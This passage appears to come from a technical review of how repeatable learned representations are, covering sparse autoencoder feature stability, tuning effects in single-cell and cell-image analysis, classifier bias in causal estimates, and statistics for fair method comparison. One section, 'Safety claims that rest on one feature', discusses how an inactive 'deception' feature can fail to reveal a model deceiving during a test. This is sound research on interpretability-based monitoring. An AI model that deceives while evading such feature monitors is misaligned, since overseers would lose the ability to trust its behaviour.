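Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. Among features with good labels, the label contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones responded to phrases such as "no longer" or to words expressing uncertainty. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

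Some features that occur in only one run have clear meanings. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs on Pythia, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

The unstable features may be different descriptions of the same underlying structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions which best summarise one run's unstable features summarise those of other runs almost as well. The runs seem to find the same region of the activation space but divide it into different features. The region is large, though, covering about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by the paper's measure of effective dimension, compared with about 620 for the stable features.

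A simulation showed that this explanation could work. The researchers generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but the individual features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

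### Sparsity and the activation function

With TopK autoencoders, a larger k improves reconstruction but makes the features less repeatable. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all from autoencoders with 16,384 features. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
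|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

At a similar sparsity, the ReLU version has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

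Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the opposite. They applied the MCC to the feature directions, and on Pythia-160M the TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80, higher than the standard ReLU ones. Many of the ReLU features were rarely active, and these lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an extra loss term that revives inactive features, which may be why their ReLU autoencoders did not have this problem. If so, the training method can reverse the ranking of the two designs.

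Very large values of k can make the features almost unrepeatable. Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders for each k on Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 entries, and counted a feature as stable if both other runs contained it. The share of stable features was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3.4% for k = 256. With k = 256, 69% of the features were never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

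### Larger dictionaries contain different features

Even if every seed gave the same result, researchers would still have to choose the number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Features that improved the reconstruction held information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

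Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for every combination, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six colour and shape features are arguably more basic.

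Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few other things. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many features are not simply sums of these parts.

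The effect of dictionary size on stability is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. In the later study, quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

### Meaningful-looking features in a random network

A clear label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The random copies serve the same purpose as an untrained-encoder control. One language model wrote a label for each sampled feature, then used the label to judge whether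 highlighted words in new passages activate the feature.

In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. The scores dropped to about chance only in a further control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores may be similar because each word in a language occurs rarely and has a consistent vector, and a random network can preserve that pattern well enough for an autoencoder to find it.

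Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores are not enough to show what autoencoders have learned from trained models, not that they have learned nothing.

Retraining sparse autoencoders with new seeds distinguishes a trained language model from a random one more clearly than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable across seeds, although many still had labels with high scores.

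### Remedies and their costs

Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts the directions features can take. It groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and builds each feature as a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features from different runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.93, while the variance explained barely changed (89.5% and 89.3%). In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres. If the runs shared these centres, they also started with the same features, which would account for part of the gain. Gerasimov and colleagues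 tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstructions.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several autoencoders, either by averaging the reconstructions of runs with different seeds or by training each new autoencoder on the error that the earlier ones left. They report better stability than a single autoencoder with the same total number of features. Combining seeds should help, because a feature with a 25% chance of appearing in one run has a 90% chance of appearing in at least one of eight independent runs (1 − 0.75⁸). However, the combined dictionary is eight times as long and contains many near-duplicates.

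Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the longer dictionary by pooling features from many runs, removing duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder had far fewer unstable features and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average labelling score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and its score on a simple probing test from 0.66 to 0.67, but the autoencoder did slightly worse on two other tests. Some features became less repeatable during this training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

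A researcher with only one run may still be able to guess which features are stable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most informative statistic was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit easily with the simulation in which features sharing a plane were the unstable ones. Someone still has to do several runs once to obtain the classifier's training examples.

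### One useful description, or the right one?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a practical way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. If they are right, some instability will remain however long training lasts, and different dictionaries will be useful for different tasks. Song and colleagues argue instead that better training can make features highly consistent. In that case, instability should shrink as designs improve, and the features that runs share should be the ones that generated the activations.

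To support their view, Song and colleagues prove that two TopK autoencoders must learn the same features, apart from order and scale, if they reconstruct the data perfectly, no two sparse codes give the same output, and the data cover enough combinations of features. In a simulation with 16 true features and a dictionary of the same size, TopK recovered the features with a score of 0.97.

Real language models are far from meeting these conditions. The TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, and for 16,384 features with k = 64, the theorem assumes a number of examples with more than 360 digits. The simulation shows that smaller samples can be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The right dictionary size for a real model is also unknown. When Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder twice as many features as the simulated data contained, it still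 recovered the true ones well (0.95), but agreement between runs fell to 0.77. With a tenth as many features as the data contained, agreement was 0.60.

The evidence supports each view for a different part of the dictionary. About half of the features in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run and account for most of the autoencoder's performance, which would be surprising if the division were arbitrary. For the unstable remainder, the plateau after long training and the shared region favour the view that several descriptions are equally good. As with the disentanglement models, agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right, since all runs of the same size may treat "blue square" as one feature.

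### Safety claims that rest on one feature

An inactive feature is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose a developer concludes that a model did not deceive anyone during a test because a feature labelled "deception" stayed inactive. That feature may not appear in another run, or may cover only some kinds of deception, while features that this run missed cover the rest. Rare concepts are a particular concern because in Song and colleagues' experiment, matched features had an average similarity of 0.96 in the most active group but only 0.51 in the least active one.

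A claim about an intervention depends less on the seed. If removing a direction from the activations stops the model from giving a certain kind of answer, that effect is real for the tested prompts, even if no other autoencoder finds the same direction. But the label given to the direction may be wrong, and the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way.

Before relying on a named feature, the developer could train several autoencoders and check that each contains a matching feature that responds to the same text. Lim and colleagues did this for their stable features and found a typical correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched pairs, but they note that this does not show that the paired features play the same causal role. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many matched pairs also have the same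 effect on the model's output, alongside how many point in similar directions. In DINOv2, the share of pairs with the same effect was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6, so results from one layer may not apply to another.

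## What happens when learned representations are used in science and medicine?

A biologist or physicist who applies a published method to new data rarely knows the true factors and often has few labels. In one public collection of about 2.89 million cell images, for example, experts have labelled 9,186, or about 0.3%. The researcher still has to choose an encoder, its starting weights and a training recipe. The published defaults usually come from a different kind of data, such as photographs of everyday objects.

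### Tuning on single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each cell. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each of tens of thousands of genes. Many entries are zero because the technique misses much of the RNA. Researchers usually compress each cell's row into a short vector before they look for cell types.

Hu and Greene (2019), in *Parameter tuning is a key part of dimensionality reduction*, tested a variational autoencoder called Tybalt on simulated cells of known types. They grouped the learned representations into as many clusters as there were cell types, then compared the clusters with the true types using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The three-layer version of Tybalt unexpectedly did worse when trained on more cells. Hu and Greene suspected the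 settings, so they tried 36 combinations of batch size, training length and layer width for each of two depths. With 30,000 cells, the three-layer networks' scores ranged from 0 to 0.96.

The two-layer version worked well throughout the search, though Hu and Greene point out that their default settings may have suited it. On three real datasets, a wider range of settings gave reasonable results. But when a method can score anywhere from 0 to 0.96 on the same data, its developers can make it look much better by tuning it. Hu and Greene call this the "Continental Breakfast Included" effect, because only certain methods get the extra tuning.

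Raimundo, Vallot and Vert (2020), in *Tuning parameters of dimensionality reduction methods for single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, measured how tuning affects five popular methods. They ran almost 1.5 million experiments on ten datasets with experimentally confirmed cell types. The table gives the average adjusted mutual information, a similar score also corrected for chance agreement.

| Method | Technique | Configurations per dataset | Default settings | Best settings |
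|---|---|---|---|---|
| scran | Principal component analysis | 384 | 0.840 | 0.868 |
| Seurat | Principal component analysis | 288 | 0.788 | 0.860 |
| ZinbWave | Matrix factorisation | 384 | 0.780 | 0.896 |
| DCA | Autoencoder | 107,520 | 0.758 | 0.885 |
| scVI | Variational autoencoder | 40,320 | 0.560 | 0.872 |

The two methods based on principal component analysis rank first and second with default settings, but take the bottom two places with the best settings. Six of the ten pairs of methods reverse order, so Kendall's τ is −0.2. The last column is an upper limit because the researchers used the true cell types to pick the best settings for each dataset. It also favours the two autoencoders because they had more than a hundred times as many attempts as the other methods.

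The search also gives some idea of how much data preparation matters. Analysts often keep only the most variable genes and normalise the counts before compressing them. For scran, the search varied the number of genes from 100 to 3,000, switched two kinds of normalisation on and off, and compared raw with logarithmic counts. The only other setting it varied was the length of the code. The best combination improved on the default by only 0.028, so scran users lose little by keeping the default settings. A bad choice could still do harm, since these averages don't include the worst settings.

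The search for scVI did not vary gene selection or normalisation, so its gain of 0.312 came from the network, the training recipe, the statistical model of the counts and the choice of seed. By default, scVI makes only 20 passes through the data, which may be too few for small datasets. With default settings, it did especially badly on two datasets with 274 and 895 cells, but tuning brought it close to a perfect score on both.

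### Encoders and starting weights for cell images

An imaging flow cytometer photographs cells individually as they flow past a detector. In *IFC-SSL-Bench*, Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues (2026) trained six self-supervised methods on such images with four encoders. Each encoder started from either random weights or weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which makes 48 combinations. One dataset shows red blood cells of eight shapes, and the other has 2.89 million images of immune cells, alone or in contact with each other.

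The table shows linear-probe results for one method, MoCo-v2. The score is macro-F1, the average of each class's F1 score, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Encoder | Red cells, random start | Red cells, ImageNet start | Immune cells, random start | Immune cells, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.651 | 0.865 | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| ConvNeXt V1 | 0.263 | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.850 |
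| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.867 | 0.836 |
| Vision transformer | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The choice of encoder and starting weights made little difference to MoCo-v2's performance on the immune cells, but on the red blood cells its score ranged from 0.263 to 0.910 depending on these choices. The lowest score came from ConvNeXt V1 with random starting weights, which had the best linear-probe score of all 48 combinations on the immune cells.

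Across all methods and encoders, ImageNet weights raised the median score by 22.5 points on red blood cells but lowered it by 2.0 points on immune cells. Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues suggest that the shapes of red blood cells have more in common with everyday photographs than the immune-cell images do. The number of channels may also matter. The red-cell images have three, like a colour photograph, but the immune-cell images have five, so the first layer of an ImageNet network must be changed to accept them.

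Some methods also worked only with certain encoders. DINO with a randomly initialised ConvNeXt V2 scored 0.846 on immune cells and 0.135 on red blood cells. The researchers left most of each method's settings at their published defaults, so they could not tell whether DINO is poorly suited to this type of encoder or only needed different settings. They recommend MoCo-v2 with a ConvNeXt encoder as a robust baseline. This is reasonable, but anyone using ConvNeXt V1 also has to choose the right starting weights.

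They also tested the Logicle transform, a standard preprocessing step in flow cytometry that rescales fluorescence values to make plots easier to read. It slightly lowered the scores. The researchers conclude that such transforms harm deep representation learning, but they tested this one only on supervised networks.

### Starting weights for medical images and embryos

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on 11 medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides. Starting from ImageNet weights consistently improved accuracy. ResNet-50 generally did better than a vision transformer of similar size, but the gap usually narrowed when both started from ImageNet weights.

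The best method depended on the starting weights and the number of labels. With random starting weights and all the labels, MoCo v3 had the highest average accuracy. Starting from ImageNet weights, DINO did best with 1% of the labels, and BYOL was slightly ahead with all of them. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans might therefore choose a different method from one with tens of thousands.

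Bundele and colleagues found no clear difference in results between supervised and self-supervised ImageNet weights in 44 pairs of runs, covering four methods on 11 datasets. The average difference was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.70. Because the interval includes both zero and moderate effects, the result doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

The benchmark in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* contains a similar result that is easy to overlook. An encoder trained with SwAV reached 86.4% when it started from random weights and 83.0% when it started from ImageNet weights, which seems to count against ImageNet. But the first encoder had made 800 passes through the embryo images and the second only 200. After 200 passes from random weights, the accuracy was 82.7%, almost the same as with the ImageNet start. (With a non-linear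 probe, the random start was 2.4 points better.)

Training length affected accuracy more than the choice between SwAV and MoCo-v2. After 200 passes through the training data, SwAV was only 0.8 points more accurate than MoCo-v2, while 600 more passes raised SwAV's accuracy by 3.7 points. The researchers did not train MoCo-v2 for longer, so it is unknown whether it would have matched SwAV's accuracy.

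### Representations that group images by experiment or microscope

The labelled immune-cell images come from four experiments. Yamachui Sitcheu and colleagues clustered the vectors of 1,169 test images and used the adjusted Rand index to check whether the clusters matched the cell classes or the experiments. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Encoder | Linear probe, macro-F1 | Agreement with cell class | Agreement with experiment |
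|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V1, random start, MoCo-v2 | 0.879 | 0.078 | 0.811 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet start, DINO | 0.872 | 0.111 | 0.212 |

The two encoders have almost the same probe score, but one arranges the images mainly by the experiment they came from. Information about cell class is still present, since clustering each experiment separately raised the first encoder's agreement with cell class to 0.159, compared with 0.086 for random groups of the same sizes. A linear probe trained on labelled images from all four experiments can learn to ignore the differences between them, so its score on those experiments is weak evidence of performance on a fifth. The study did not test whether its encoders transfer to independent data.

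The zebrafish encoder grouped its images first by which of two microscopes had taken them, and only then by the embryos' condition. On 696 images from a different laboratory and a third microscope, it still scored 81.3% without retraining, compared with 75.9% for an existing supervised model. The task was easy, though, since it only required telling apart normal embryos, dead embryos and badly cropped pictures.

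Technical differences in the data do more harm when they correlate with the outcome being predicted. Suppose a pathology model can identify which scanner produced an image, and the hospital that owns one of the scanners treats mostly severe cases. A classifier could then predict severity from the scanner and score well on images from the same hospitals, but fail at a hospital where scanner and severity are unrelated. Testing on images from a hospital left out of training would reveal this problem, but testing on a random split of the pooled images would not.

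### Untrained networks for particle tracks

A time projection chamber (TPC) is a gas-filled detector. A charged particle that crosses it leaves a trail of electrons, which the detector records as a set of points, each with a position and an amount of charge. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) used data from four experiments with two such detectors to test whether an encoder trained on one simple task would be useful for other tasks, experiments and detectors.

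They compared two encoders. The ResNet, with about 21.4 million weights, combines neighbouring points step by step. The PointNet, with about 84,000, processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each output across all points. Both produce 512 numbers. The researchers trained each encoder on a labelled two-class task, froze it and fitted probes for the other tasks. For comparison, they also fitted probes to untrained copies of both encoders and included a baseline that always guesses the most common class. The table gives macro-F1 for a linear probe, with encoders trained on data from the same detector.

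| Task | Encoder | Always the most common class | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20, particle and energy | ResNet | 0.235 | 0.884 | 0.973 |
| Magnesium-20, particle and energy | PointNet | 0.235 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Oxygen-16, number of tracks | ResNet | 0.217 | 0.511 | 0.626 |
| Oxygen-16, number of tracks | PointNet | 0.217 | 0.758 | 0.794 |
| Boron-10, number of tracks | ResNet | 0.341 | 0.515 | 0.626 |
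| Boron-10, number of tracks | PointNet | 0.341 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

Replacing the trivial baseline with an untrained encoder improved the score more than then training that encoder did. This was true for all 16 combinations of task, encoder and training data with the linear probe, and for 14 of the 16 with a non-linear probe. The untrained PointNet also beat the trained ResNet on every task, although it has only about 1/256 as many weights.

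Its design may explain why. An untrained PointNet applies the same random functions to every point and keeps each function's maximum. These maxima probably reflect how far a track extends in many directions and how much charge it left. The researchers labelled the magnesium events by the particles' range and energy, so these maxima may contain most of what determines the labels, even without training.

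Whether the claim holds for all 16 combinations depends partly on the metric. On the boron task, always guessing the most common class gives 51.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.341, because the other class has an F1 of zero. The untrained ResNet raises macro-F1 to 0.515 but accuracy only to 52.1%. Training it on the oxygen data raises accuracy to 62.7%. Measured by accuracy, training contributed more than the untrained network in both boron settings with a ResNet, so the claim holds in 14 of the 16 combinations.

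A gain of a few percentage points can also be valuable. With the non-linear probe, training on the oxygen data raised PointNet's accuracy on the boron task from 89.7% to 95.0%, cutting its errors by about half. Training on data from the other detector was almost as useful, giving an accuracy of 93.6%. With these data, choosing PointNet over the ResNet mattered more than the choice of training data.

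### Accurate predictions and biased effects

Scientists often want to use a classifier's predictions to calculate something else, such as the effect of a treatment. For *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed groups of three garden ants after applying one of two kinds of microparticle to one ant in each group. They wanted to know which kind made the other two ants groom the treated ant more. They assigned the particles at random, so the difference in grooming between the two kinds measures the causal effect. Three observers who didn't know which particles an ant had received annotated all 44 ten-minute videos.

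An accurate classifier can still get this difference wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 frames for each kind of particle, and ants groom in 100 frames with particle A and 60 with particle B. The true effect is 10% − 6% = 4 percentage points. Two classifiers each make 60 mistakes in the 2,000 frames, so both are 97% accurate:

- One misses 30 grooming frames in each group. It reports 7% and 3%, and the difference is still 4 points.
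- The other misses 60 grooming frames with particle A and none with particle B. It reports 4% and 6%, a difference of −2 points, so the effect appears to be reversed.

The bias in the effect is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. If the classifier gives yes-or-no answers and its error rate is ε, the bias can be as large as ε divided by the share of frames in the smaller group. Here the limit is 0.03/0.5, or 6 percentage points, which equals the second classifier's bias. High accuracy lowers this limit, but it rules out a serious bias only if the effect is much larger than the error rate.

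Cadei and colleagues measured how large the bias is in practice by training 6,480 small classifiers on the outputs of six frozen image encoders. They varied which videos had labels, which part of the encoder's output they used, and the classifier's depth, target, learning rate and seed. They compared each estimated effect with the one from the human annotations. Even among classifiers with a balanced accuracy above 95% (the average of the accuracy on grooming frames and on other frames), the estimated effect was off by up to 50% in either direction.

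Labelling videos at random gave less biased estimates than labelling only one batch or one position under the camera, especially when few videos had labels. A classifier trained on only one position can come to rely on the background there. Five of the six encoders had similar ranges of bias despite differences in accuracy. The sixth, a masked autoencoder, did clearly worse, perhaps because it represents the background in more detail than the tiny ants.

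Rounding the predictions also adds bias. Suppose a classifier correctly gives every frame with particle A a 45% chance of grooming and every frame with particle B a 35% chance. The difference is 10 percentage points, but rounding to yes or no makes every prediction "no", and the effect disappears. In a simulation by Cadei and colleagues, rounding changed an effect of 0.22 to 0.26, and more data did not correct the error. Rounding also increased the average bias in the ant experiment. Many software libraries return rounded predictions by default, so users can introduce this error without choosing to round.

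The average of the unrounded predictions may also differ from the true grooming rate. The classifiers' training loss gave extra weight to grooming frames because they are rare, and such weighting generally raises the predicted probabilities.

Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, give a condition under which the estimated effect is correct. If Y is the true outcome, g(X) the prediction from a video frame, T the treatment and W the other relevant conditions, such as the batch, the condition is

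E[Y − g(X) | T, W] = 0.

The predictions may be wrong for individual frames, but their errors must average to zero within each combination of treatment and conditions. This requirement is stricter than necessary for estimating a simple difference between groups. The classifier that misses 30 grooming frames in each group doesn't meet it, but still gives the right effect because the errors cancel when one group is subtracted from the other.

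Checking the condition requires labels from the experiment in question, which the researcher may not have. The follow-up study therefore proposes that, once the true behaviour is known, the encoder's representation should contain no further information about the treatment or the other experimental conditions. This would match the blinding of the human observers. A representation that groups images by experiment, as the immune-cell encoder's does, could easily violate this requirement.

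To approximate the requirement, the researchers reweighted the training data so that behaviour and experimental conditions were no longer correlated. They trained a model on a separate annotated ant experiment, which had different treatments and a lower-quality recording set-up, and applied it to the original videos without using their labels. They report a valid estimate of the effect but acknowledge that nobody can verify the requirement on a new experiment without labels. Yao and colleagues had reduced bias on the same videos with an invariance penalty, but used labels from some of those videos.

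### Choosing settings with few labels

In all these fields, settings that worked well on one dataset could work poorly on another, and a high score on a standard test did not guarantee a good answer to the scientist's question. Researchers therefore need a way to choose settings for their own data.

Choosing hyperparameters without labels worked badly for the single-cell methods. Raimundo and colleagues tuned each method on each dataset with a heuristic based on the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are. Four of the five methods then scored lower than with their defaults. DCA fell from 0.758 to 0.583 and scVI from 0.560 to 0.510, while only ZinbWave improved, from 0.780 to 0.825. New defaults based on scores against known cell types matched or beat the old ones for every method. They raised scVI to 0.709, still well below the 0.840 that scran reaches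 with its original defaults.

Comparisons between methods may be unreliable when there are very few labels. With 37 labelled training images of immune cells, DINO with a randomly initialised ConvNeXt V2 had a macro-F1 of 0.474, well above the best supervised network's 0.371. But the standard deviation of DINO's score was 0.065, so a difference of a few hundredths between two self-supervised methods would mean little.

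Using the labels to measure the quantity of interest directly also helps. In the ant experiment, Cadei and colleagues set aside 1,000 random frames from the videos that the classifiers had not trained on. The bias in the treatment effect on these frames had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the bias on the full dataset. For balanced accuracy on the same frames, the correlation was −0.42, so more accurate classifiers tended to be less biased, but accuracy predicted the bias less well. When only one batch of videos had labels for training, the classifier with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18%, and the one with the smallest validation bias underestimated it by 11%.

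## How can published methods be compared fairly?

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each run of either method produces a score from a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 2, and only the seed differs between runs. A research group runs an older method once and its own method 20 times, then publishes the older method's only score next to the best of its own 20. On average, the group's method will lead by about 3.7 points.

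The size of the lead follows from the distribution of a maximum. Let F(v) be the probability that one run scores v or less. The best of k independent runs is v or less only if all k of them are, so

P(best of k ≤ v) = F(v)ᵏ.

One run scores 73 or less with probability 0.933. All 20 runs do so with probability 0.933²⁰, or about 0.25, so the best of them exceeds 73 three times out of four. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the expected best score:

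| Runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 |

If the group varied the settings instead of the seed, part of the lead may be real, because a good learning rate will also help other users. But the older method might have improved just as much with the same search. Choosing the best run on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data removes the benefit of a lucky score, but not the advantage of a longer search.

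### Scores at every tuning budget

The best score depends on how many configurations a group tried, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of random configurations tried. The group can calculate this curve without extra training from the trials it has already run. It uses the share of those trials that scored at or below a given value to estimate the probability that a random configuration would do so.

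For example, suppose four trials scored 60, 64, 68 and 72. The shares of trials that scored no higher than each of these values are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 1. For a budget of two trials, squaring the shares gives 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 1. The differences between successive squares, starting from 0, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which are the probabilities that each score is the best one. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives an expected best score of 68.5, compared with 66 for a budget of one.

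Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased downward. In the example, the formula can count the same trial twice. Averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials gives 69.3 instead. The bias matters most near the right-hand end of the curve, where the budget is close to the number of trials.

Which method scores higher can depend on how many hyperparameter configurations are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a task that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and the network did better after that. One trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so the same number of trials took much longer for the network.

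Another test compared ways of using ELMo, a pretrained language encoder. With less than two hours of computing, a classifier did best with older word vectors instead of ELMo. It did best with ELMo frozen when given between six hours and a day, and with ELMo updated during training when given ten days. An earlier study had concluded that freezing was better, which was correct only for the middle range.

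A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would not have hurt it. If the other method wins, its extra tuning may be the reason. Dodge and colleagues point out that even equal budgets don't make a comparison completely fair, because researchers already know which ranges of settings suit a popular method.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

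Reporting averages instead of the best run removes the false lead, but a small real difference can still disappear in the noise. Suppose one method is better by δ points and the scores of both have standard deviation σ. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs per method is then about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

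where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the standard normal distribution for the 5% and 80% targets. With σ = 2 and δ = 1, this is 63 runs. With five runs per method, the same formula gives 3.5 points as the smallest difference that the researcher could expect to detect.

Few runs are enough when the difference is large compared with the noise. Pendharkar used three seeds, which was reasonable because a probe recovered the hidden bit with an accuracy of 1.00 under one objective and 0.51 under another, with standard deviations of at most 0.02. Pairing the runs also reduces the number needed. If both methods use the same data split and seed in each pair, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 as a result, 32 pairs are enough instead of 63.

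### Which variation should the runs include?

Researchers who report several seeds usually change only the initial weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested whether this captures most of the variation. On five tasks with images, text and proteins, they varied one source at a time over 200 runs. Drawing new training and test sets from the available data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as reordering the training data or repeating the whole hyperparameter search.

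Runs that share a data split and a tuned configuration also share any luck that comes with them. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k.

With V = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.83, about the same as the average of five independent runs. More runs cannot reduce the variance below 0.8.

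Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two independent repeats, each with its own hyperparameter search. When they varied everything except the search, 100 runs were as precise as between 2 and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 independent repeats. A group that has computing time for only one search should therefore at least vary the data split, data order and augmentation along with the initial weights.

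They also simulated how often different rules for comparing methods lead to the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each method, with a threshold typical of published gains, missed about 75% of real improvements and had a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Their own rule uses an estimate of the probability that method A beats method B in a paired run. A counts as better if the confidence interval for this probability has a lower bound above 0.5 and an upper bound above 0.75. This rule missed about 30% of real improvements and had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

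They recommend 29 runs per method for this rule, fewer than 63 because it is meant to detect larger differences. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to an average lead of 1.9 points. An average lead of 1 point gives a 64% chance, which is below their threshold for a meaningful improvement.

### Are some seeds really better than others?

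Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that much of the variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings and split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Although the networks made different mistakes, they made almost the same number of mistakes on new pictures.

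Each network gets some borderline pictures right and others wrong, almost as if by independent coin flips. Jordan estimated how much accuracy would vary on unlimited test data from the same source by subtracting the variance that such coin flips would cause from the observed variance.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimate for unlimited test data (points) |
|---|---|---|
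| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Based on the first row, choosing the best of 20 seeds on the test set would raise the reported accuracy by about 0.28 points but the accuracy on new pictures by only about 0.01. For BERT-Large, most of the gain from choosing the best seed would carry over to new data, so training several times and keeping the best model makes sense.

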